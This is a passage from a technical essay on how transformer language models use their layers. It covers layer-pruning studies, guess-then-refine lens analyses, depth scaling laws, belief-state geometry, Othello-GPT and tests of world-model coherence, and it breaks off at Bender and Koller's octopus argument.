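$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l \rVert\, \lVert h_{l+n} \rVert}\right)$$

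They deleted the block with the smallest angle and then trained the model briefly to repair the join, a step they call healing. The smallest angles were mostly in the deeper layers, but the final layer changed the hidden state a lot, so they had to keep it.

On MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions, scores stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers were removed from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and about 20% from Qwen models. Scores on yes/no questions about a passage followed a similar pattern. A simpler method, which removed the deepest layers except the last without measuring any angles, worked about as well after healing.

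A multiple-choice score depends only on whether the right option ranks first, whereas the next-token loss is sensitive to every change in the probabilities. After healing, this loss rose slowly but steadily with each layer removed. Llama-2-70B also did worse on two other tests as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short text.

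Gromov and colleagues tested whether small errors accumulate when the pruned model has to write a long answer. They had it write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering, and its score again stayed fairly flat. They tentatively conclude that deep layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

This is a serious problem for the refinement view, because mathematics is where one step most obviously needs the result of another. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of layer removal all found mathematics to be the exception. But a general loss of precision could produce part of the same pattern, because one wrong digit makes a solution wrong, while an explanation of an exam answer can still be acceptable if it contains a clumsy sentence.

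The small angles between successive hidden states can also occur when each layer adds something entirely new. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to everything already in the stream. The hidden state then has length $\sqrt{40}$ after 40 layers and $\sqrt{41}$ after 41, and the angle between the two states is only about 9 degrees.

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how similar hidden states would be under such a scheme and compared the result with sixteen language models. In fifteen of them, the states were even more similar than the scheme predicts. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the excess to correlations between the updates of different layers, and they warn against reading it as a sign that models leave their depth unused. Deleting a layer is a much better test of its importance than measuring how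 little the residual stream changes direction.

### From common words to the right word

If layers refine a prediction, we should be able to follow it from layer to layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) does this in four models using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions are among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of". After the final layer, only about a third are. About 80% of the early predictions of these common tokens change before the final layer, as do nearly all early predictions of rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

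The lens could have caused the pattern, since common tokens appear far more often than rare ones in its training. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained another lens with the most common token's influence reduced a thousandfold. That token still dominated the early predictions, so the early hidden states do seem to contain little information about the next token.

The tuned lens has to produce a prediction at every layer, and without information about the context, the best it can produce is the general frequency of each token. That is not quite the same as making a guess. The experiment does not show that later layers start from this early prediction and improve it. Changing four predictions out of five is also more than a small correction. The word "refine" describes the later layers better than the early ones.

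One of their causal interventions supports this division. They ran a model on a sentiment question, which calls for "positive" or "negative", and copied the hidden state at the answer position into a run on an exam question, which calls for A, B, C or D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after a transition partway up the stack. By that point, the hidden state has fixed the set of possible answers, and the remaining layers only choose among them.

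The layer at which the correct token becomes the top prediction varies widely. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words like "the" first rank top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer such as "New York City" ranks top at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once "New" is in the text, the rest is easier to predict. So more layers remain for small adjustments when a token is easy to predict than when it is hard.

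### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues made the most detailed case for refinement. They tested it on mathematics, where they expected to find evidence against it. Most of their measurements come from Llama 3.1 70B working on ten GSM8K problems.

They began with the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream it joins:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

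The architecture itself causes layers' contributions to shrink somewhat with depth, relative to the stream they are added to. Each step rescales its input to a standard size, so before training all contributions are about equally large, while the stream keeps growing. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most training recipes penalise large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, relative contributions stayed high through the first half of the layers and then dropped sharply near the middle, especially those of attention, rather than declining gradually. They grew again in the last few layers.

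The contributions changed direction at the same point. Through much of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing stream, erasing some of it. From the middle on, they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there.

Size alone does not settle how much a contribution matters. Csordás and colleagues therefore skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed. With a bar for the values in the altered run, the measure is

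$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

If this is 0, layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before. If it is 1, the change is as large as the layer's normal contribution. They took the maximum over all tokens and prompts so that even a rare dependency would count. This partly answers the objection about averages, though rare dependencies have few chances to appear in ten problems.

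Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, yet changed the model's output about as much. The late layers therefore help with the current prediction, but mostly independently of each other.

In a variant of the experiment, they skipped a layer only at tokens up to a random point in the text and measured the effect only on tokens after that point. This isolates what a layer computes for later tokens to use, such as the information that "keys" is plural in the "keys to the cabinet" example, which the model needs three tokens later. Except for a few layers at the very top, the second half of the stack had almost no effect on later tokens. The logit lens began to converge on the final prediction at about the depth where these effects faded.

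The same division appeared in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and instruction tuning made little difference to it. The division may not be specific to language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in transformers trained on protein sequences, late layers also mainly make small adjustments, although in one, ESM3, the weakest layers are mostly the earliest.

Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers seem not to depend on each other's results at earlier tokens, and the model begins to combine information across the text only at around layer 40. From then on, all the earlier layers matter. Models with similar designs and training can evidently divide computation differently among their layers.

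### Harder questions and larger models

A model that solves a problem in steps should need more layers for a problem with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*. If $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at later tokens, the score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

This is an average layer number, weighted by importance, so it rises when later layers matter more. They computed it for questions from MQuAKE, which require chaining different numbers of facts, and for mathematics problems from MATH, which are labeled by difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with the number of facts or with difficulty.

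They also examined single prompts by replacing one token's hidden state at a given layer with an uninformative average. If the output changes, the model still needed that token's information at that depth. In a sum with several operations, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle of the stack. If the model did the operations in order, it should have needed the numbers for the later operations for longer, because it could not use them until it had the earlier results. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

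These results are evidence against the idea that transformers generally use more layers for harder problems. Transformers could still compute in sequential steps within the first half of their layers, and a few such steps might not change the score. Researchers have traced some two-step computations through the layers on individual prompts.

Next, Csordás and colleagues asked what a larger model does with its extra layers. One possibility is that it repeats the smaller model's computation in its early layers and then does something new. Another is that it spreads the same computation over more layers. To compare these, they took Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and with 14 billion parameters and, for every pair of layers, trained a linear map $f$ to predict the large model's hidden state from the small model's. The error of each map was

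$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{14B}} - f(h^{\text{1.5B}}) \rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{14B}} \rVert}$$

Layers matched best at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted a layer halfway up the large one. Spreading out the same computation would produce this pattern. However, the result comes from only one pair of models, and the error depends mostly on the largest components of the hidden state. If the 14-billion-parameter model performed an extra step on a small share of tokens, the maps could miss it.

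The most direct evidence that transformers can use depth differently comes from models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic. The models had only 244 million parameters, but they used more of their layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was clearer when they were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions, whose numbers are arbitrary. This change also raised accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, from 41% to 48% in the standard design and from 36% to 63% in one that reuses the same layers several times.

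By contrast, fine-tuning an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the same arithmetic barely changed how it used its depth. This suggests that training on ordinary text to predict the next token, more than the transformer design, leads most layers to refine the same prediction. But the evidence is thin, because Csordás and colleagues judged depth use in the small models by inspecting four examples.

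### Three ways for depth to lower the loss

The late layers may add only small corrections, but deeper models are still better. Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after they allowed for width. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked how quickly extra layers lower the loss, since different uses of depth predict different rates. They distinguish three:

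- In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds more abstract features out of earlier ones. Simple inputs should need fewer layers, and a deeper model should add new kinds of layer on top of those it shares with a shallower one.
- In *procedural assembly*, the layers follow a smooth path from the embedding to the final vector. Extra layers divide the path into smaller steps, much as more short lines give a better drawing of a curve.
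- In *ensemble averaging*, many layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel.

They first measured how far each layer turns the hidden state. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned it by small and similar amounts for 99.6% of tokens. For the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the state stopped changing early. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last layers made large turns at every depth. These results suggest that compositional assembly describes the middle layers poorly, although it may still describe the first and last layers.

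For the loss, Liu and colleagues proposed a formula with separate terms for width and depth. If $m$ is the width of the residual stream, $L$ the number of layers and $D$ the amount of training text, then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted this to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained at many sizes. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, and the width exponent at 0.98 ± 0.08. The formula missed the measured losses by 0.4% on average.

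With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the depth term. With an exponent of 1.2, doubling divides the term by 2.3, and the error range puts that divisor between 1.9 and 2.8. Liu and colleagues proposed the formula, which fits well, but did not derive it.

To find out which use of depth gives an exponent near 1, they trained small residual networks without attention (the students), with 6 to 48 layers, to imitate a 128-layer network (the teacher). When the teacher had different random weights in every layer, its hidden states followed a jagged path that no student could copy step by step, and the students' exponent was about 1. When the teacher reused the same weights in every layer, its path was smooth, and the exponent rose to about 3 once training had converged.

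A short calculation explains both numbers. In an ensemble of $L$ layers, each layer contributes an error of about $1/L$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is only about $\sqrt{L}$ times the size of one error, or $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$. Near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as $1/L$. On a smooth path, each layer's error is only about $1/L^2$. The total error is then about $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L^2 = 1/L^{3/2}$, and the loss falls as $1/L^3$.

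Real language models have an exponent close to 1, and the updates of neighbouring layers are nearly at right angles, which is evidence against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensemble averaging is the likely explanation. However, one of their own results weakens the argument from the exponent. When the smooth teacher gave sharply peaked probabilities, the students' exponent was also about 1, because training had not converged. Next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked too, so the argument holds only if language-model training is close enough to convergence for the exponent to be informative.

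Liu and colleagues also allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. In their example, Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". After corrupting the embeddings of "The Space Needle", they restored one hidden state at a time and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Two separate groups of layers mattered for this recovery, an earlier one that collected information about the Space Needle and a later one that extracted "Seattle" at the word "downtown". If the number of jobs stayed fixed, extra layers would enlarge the groups, and the loss could still fall as $1/L$.

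### What averaging can and cannot remove

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*, studied a model simple enough to separate the errors that averaging removes from those that it leaves. Each of its $L$ layers makes its own prediction $f_l$ from the same context, and the output is their average. If the correct value is $y$, layer $l$ has the error $e_l = f_l - y$, and the expected squared error of the output is

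$$R_L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{L^2}\left(\sum_l \mathbb{E}[e_l^2] + \sum_{l \neq k} \mathbb{E}[e_l e_k]\right)$$

Let $A$ be the average squared error of a single layer, and let $C$ be the average product of the errors of two different layers. The first sum has $L$ terms and the second has $L(L-1)$, so

$$R_L = \frac{A}{L} + \frac{L-1}{L}\,C = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

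$C$ is the part of the error that the layers share. $A - C$ is the part that varies between them, and only this part shrinks as layers are added.

Suppose every layer's prediction is too high by 1, plus a further error of +2 or −2 that is random and independent for each layer. A single layer is off by 3 or −1, so its average squared error is $A = (9 + 1)/2 = 5$. The random parts of two layers cancel on average, so $C = 1$. Averaging 4 layers gives a squared error of $1 + 4/4 = 2$, and averaging 16 gives $1 + 4/16 = 1.25$. The squared error never falls below 1, however many layers are averaged, because averaging cannot remove the error of 1 that all the layers share.

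Peng and colleagues point out that this equation does not by itself imply that the loss falls as $1/L$, since $A$ and $C$ could also change with depth, so they measured both. Their models had to find the two items in the context most similar to a test item and average their labels, which extends the copying step of an induction head. With ordinary softmax attention, $A - C$ and $C$ both settled to constants as depth increased, and the reducible error fell roughly as $1/L$ for every type of data they tried. With linear attention, which lacks the softmax and cannot concentrate on the relevant items, the error stopped falling after one or two layers.

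The experiment suggests why layers might come to act as an ensemble. Each layer can pick out roughly the right items, but none can split its attention exactly evenly between two of them and ignore the rest. However, the averaging was built into the main experiment, because no layer could change the representation of the context for the next, so the layers could not build on each other. When Peng and colleagues relaxed this and other simplifications one at a time, they saw similar signs of $1/L$ scaling. They do not claim that the same mechanism operates in full language models.

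### Dependence between layers

An ensemble of independent estimates makes a prediction that researchers can test, namely that a layer's update should stay much the same whether or not the layers just before it have run. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested this in Pythia and in two other open families, OLMo and Amber. If $g_j(h)$ is what layer $j$ adds to a hidden state $h$, the part of its update that depends on an earlier layer $i$ is

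$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

For groups of three or more layers, they subtracted everything that smaller subsets could explain, leaving only what the layers produce together. They then divided the size of this joint part by the size of the last layer's actual update.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ratio for pairs of neighbouring layers rose from 0.30 at the start of training to 0.54 at the end, and the ratio for runs of six layers rose from 0.02 to 1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because other parts of the update may partly cancel the joint part. The rise appeared in all seven models and for every run length from two to six, so training makes the layers more dependent on each other.

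The joint part also matters to the output. Kim and Lim removed it from the stream and compared the damage with that from removing a random vector of the same length. Removing the joint part did more damage in every comparison, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 809, while removing the random vector only doubled it. In Amber-7B, the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

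These results contradict the simplest version of the refinement view, in which layers work independently and the model adds up their answers. They are compatible with a version in which each layer corrects the remaining errors of earlier layers. Suppose one layer raises the logit of "are", and the next raises it further only if it is still too low. The second layer's update depends on the first, but it adjusts the same estimate and doesn't use the first layer's result to take a new step.

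The findings also agree better with those of Csordás and colleagues than they first appear to. In Pythia-410M, the strongest dependence was in a band of fairly early layers, and in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the first half of the stack affected each other most. Kim and Lim examined only neighbouring layers, so their measure would miss cases where a late layer uses a result from a much earlier one.

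## The view that accurate prediction requires modelling what the text is about

One proposed explanation for why the output looks like comprehension is the training objective. Neither building step by step nor refining a guess explains this resemblance. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the idea that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. They call this intuition natural but not formal. Part of it can be made formal, and that part is stronger than critics sometimes allow.

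### What the loss measures

Suppose that after a context $x$ the text continues with token $y$ with true probability $p(y \mid x)$, and that the model gives it probability $q(y \mid x)$. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ splits the expected loss in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}}_{\text{divergence of model from source}}$$

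The entropy depends only on the text, so training cannot lower it. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by bringing $q$ closer to $p$.

For example, suppose writers continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 90% of the time and "were" 10% of the time. The entropy is then 0.33. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69, of which 0.37 is divergence.

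The loss also measures how well the model compresses text. With a suitable code, the model can be used to store a text in about $-\log_2 q(\text{text})$ bits, which is its total loss on that text. The divergence is the average number of extra bits per token needed because the model's predictions differ from the source's probabilities. A better predictor can use any regularity in the text, from spelling to plot, to shorten the file.

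Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, discusses an ideal case, a predictor $M$ that Ray Solomonoff proposed. It averages over all computer programs that could have produced the text so far and gives shorter programs more weight. For any source $\mu$ that a program can compute, $M$ gives every text at least a fixed fraction $c$ of its true probability. Over a text of any length, the bits it wastes therefore add up to

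$$\log_2 \frac{\mu(\text{text})}{M(\text{text})} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{c}$$

So a predictor can get close to the entropy by searching for short programs that could have produced the data. This does not show that such a search is the only way. Also, nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because $M$ is not computable.

Chedid also splits the divergence in a way that applies to real models. If $X$ is the context, $Y$ the next token and $Z$ the vector from which the model predicts, the average divergence is

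$$I(Y; X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[ D\big(p(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,q(Y \mid Z)\big) \right]$$

The first term is the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the vector. The second is the error the output map makes in turning the vector into probabilities. Neither term can be negative, so if their sum is small, the vector must have kept nearly all the context's information about the next token. This is the strongest result in favour of the view because it applies to the inside of the model as well as its output.

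### Why the last gains depend on content

A model can lower its loss considerably without modelling what the text is about. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the mathematician Geordie Williamson shows samples from a small transformer at different stages of training on Shakespeare. After 200 steps it produces near-random letters, and after 2,400 it produces a passable imitation that makes no sense.

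To predict text well, a model needs more than counts of which words follow which, because even short, reasonable phrases may never have occurred before. When Williamson wrote, for example, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna".

His main example is a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* with one token hidden. The sentence describes the points at which a certain map has a special property, and the hidden token comes right after "but not at". Anyone used to reading proofs can guess that it is a symbol for a point. The paragraph alone does not determine which point, but a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost certain.

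Suppose five symbols are equally likely given only the style of the proof. A model that uses only style then has an expected loss of $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, at this token. A model that follows the proof and gives the right symbol a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. It can achieve this lower loss only by using the content of the proof. Williamson concludes that a system that predicts very well necessarily has some sort of understanding.

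The weak point of this argument is its condition that the model predicts "very well". If one token in a thousand is like this one, getting all of them right lowers the average loss by only 0.0016. A model's loss could therefore be very close to the entropy of the text even if the model couldn't follow any proofs. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, so it is also hard to tell how much of current models' loss is divergence.

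### Tracking a hidden process

Shai and colleagues make the argument precise for a simple kind of source, a *hidden Markov model*. This is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The observer gets the tokens but not the states. To predict as well as possible, the observer has to keep a probability for each state, called a *belief state*, and update it after every token. If $\eta$ is the row of probabilities before token $x$, then afterwards it is

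$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, is the probability of $x$ under the old belief.

One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three states. $S_0$ emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, $S_1$ emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, and $S_R$ emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to $S_0$. An observer who joins at an unknown moment initially assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

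Say the first token is 1. It cannot have come from $S_0$. It came from $S_1$ with weight 1/3, in which case the process is now in $S_R$, or from $S_R$ with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case it is now in $S_0$. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives 2/3 for $S_R$ and 1/3 for $S_0$. Continuing in the same way gives this table:

| Tokens so far | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Probability that 0 comes next |
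|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally uncertain after "10" and after "01". But if that token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that represented both sequences the same way, because they give the same prediction for the next token, would get the one after it wrong half the time.

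A theorem shows that a recurrent network, which carries forward only its current state, can predict each next token as well as possible only if that state contains everything in the past that helps predict the whole future. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens again, so it doesn't need to store a running summary. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and they tested it by experiment.

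### Belief states in the residual stream

They first trained a small transformer on a process with three states and three tokens. Each belief about the current state corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the points form a fractal. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the final hidden state to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, which shows that fitting a linear map to arbitrary data does not produce the fractal.

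A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the model's representations of these states matched distances between the beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between the next-token probabilities ($R^2$ = 0.31). So the model kept information it did not need to predict the next token. For this process, the linear map worked on the hidden states of all layers together but not on those of any single layer.

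These processes have three to five states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the belief representations to check whether the model uses them. They mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So optimal prediction on that task does not require this geometry, although training produced it.

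*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to real language. A language model generated ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a separate model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear readout from this model's hidden states identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the model that generated the text.

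A control model, trained on text in which the switches went to any of the other seven directions, reached 52% on the same test documents. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from recognising the current direction in the recent words, and having learned the ring adds a little. The two models did equally well before the first switch in a document, when the ring could not help.

Evidence from ordinary language models is still limited. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Interventions supported only one of these five. That group seems to track grammatical person, and it scored 0.42 in the intervention test, not far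 above the 0.36 for a randomly assembled group.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. The board position serves as the belief state, since it determines which moves are possible from then on.

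Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model received no rules, no board, and no information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

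They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the hidden state until the probe's output for one square changed, and repeated this at each later layer. If the model computes its moves from this representation, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. They differed by an average of 2.68 moves without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This last result is the most impressive, because the model cannot have memorized moves for positions that never occur.

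*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes with these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board.

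A probe could score fairly well just from knowing where players have placed discs, without tracking any changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated this baseline accuracy. The linear black/white probe fell below the baseline, whereas the probe with relative labels covered 92% of the distance from the baseline to perfect accuracy. So the model represents the changes of colour.

Nanda and colleagues also found that early in a game, the correct board appears in earlier layers than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move the order is sometimes reversed, and this becomes more common towards the end. The model may have learned shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. It still uses the board, since editing it late in the game changes the predictions as expected. However, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports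 that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% by move 58.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited this work to support the claim that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the interventions establish only that the model acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. That is more than surface statistics, but Othello-GPT trained on one small, fully determined world, with far more games than it would need to see every kind of position.

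### Accurate predictions from incoherent maps

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. It proves that a model that always allows exactly the legal next tokens also allows exactly the legal sequences, so it has recovered the rules. The guarantee is much weaker for a model that is only almost right.

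Their example is a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it contains no information about the state of the board. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model's loss is also close to the entropy of the moves.

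Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides, using either shortest routes or random walks between the endpoints. For the detours in the last column, they replaced 10% of the model's turns with random legal ones.

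| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Same continuations from the same state | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes fails almost completely when it has to leave its usual path, although both models appear to have learned the city's layout by the measures in the first two columns. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets in physically impossible directions. That model still found a valid route 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns, so a model can fail a strict test of coherence and be good enough for most purposes.

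The results for Othello depend on the training data in the same way. The model trained on random games passed the tests, but one trained on about 112,000 real tournament games failed them and broke down as soon as Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves. The random-game result is the best defence of Othello-GPT, since the evidence that it represents the board comes mainly from that version. The result is less reassuring about language models. People write with a purpose, so in this respect their text is more like tournament games than random ones, although it is also far more varied.

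Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is out of date, but the result shows that correct answers alone cannot establish that a model represents the situation coherently.

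### What low loss leaves open

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can apply what they have learned to new tasks. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999), then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The formulas that best described its force predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

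Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello models to output the board. The boards often contained errors but allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) links this pattern to the weaker training signal for squares that do not affect the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the set-up for the orbits was at fault. It cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random starting vector, so the starting vectors carried no information about which bins were close in space. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, then varied how many past positions the transformer could use.

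When a model was given only the last two positions, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from its hidden states almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.999), but the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). When a model was given 100 positions, the reverse was true. The first model seems to compute forces, as Newton did, and the second to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues only probed these models, so they have not shown that either one uses these quantities.

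This answers the objection that transformers cannot learn such models, but it also shows a gap in the argument from prediction. The loss is an average over the training distribution, so errors in situations that never occur there do not affect it. Two models with the same outputs also have the same loss, however they compute those outputs. Chedid's result requires the final vector to keep the relevant information, but does not require the model to obtain it in any particular way.

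A defender of the view can argue that a model is too small to memorise its training text, so it has to find a compact description, and what the text is about is often the most compact one available. That is plausible, and Othello-GPT is an example. But an ellipse is also a compact description of an orbit, and it leaves out the forces that produce the orbit. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the model that fitted ellipses was less sensitive to noise than the one that computed forces. It therefore predicted more accurately over many steps, and selecting for low loss alone would have favoured it.

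## The view that the behaviour is not comprehension

Sceptics can accept that models predict text accurately and still deny that they understand it. They make two independent arguments. The conceptual argument is that meaning connects language to something outside language, so no system could learn it from text alone. The empirical argument is that models may get their right answers from a large number of narrow rules, none of which captures what the text is about. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

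### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ that pairs expressions $e$ with the communicative intents $i$ that speakers use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. Intents concern things outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened. The paper argues that a system trained only on *form*, the marks or sounds themselves, cannot learn meaning, because its data contain the expressions but not the intents.

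They illustrate this with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.
2. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. Eventually it can predict B's replies accurately.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent.
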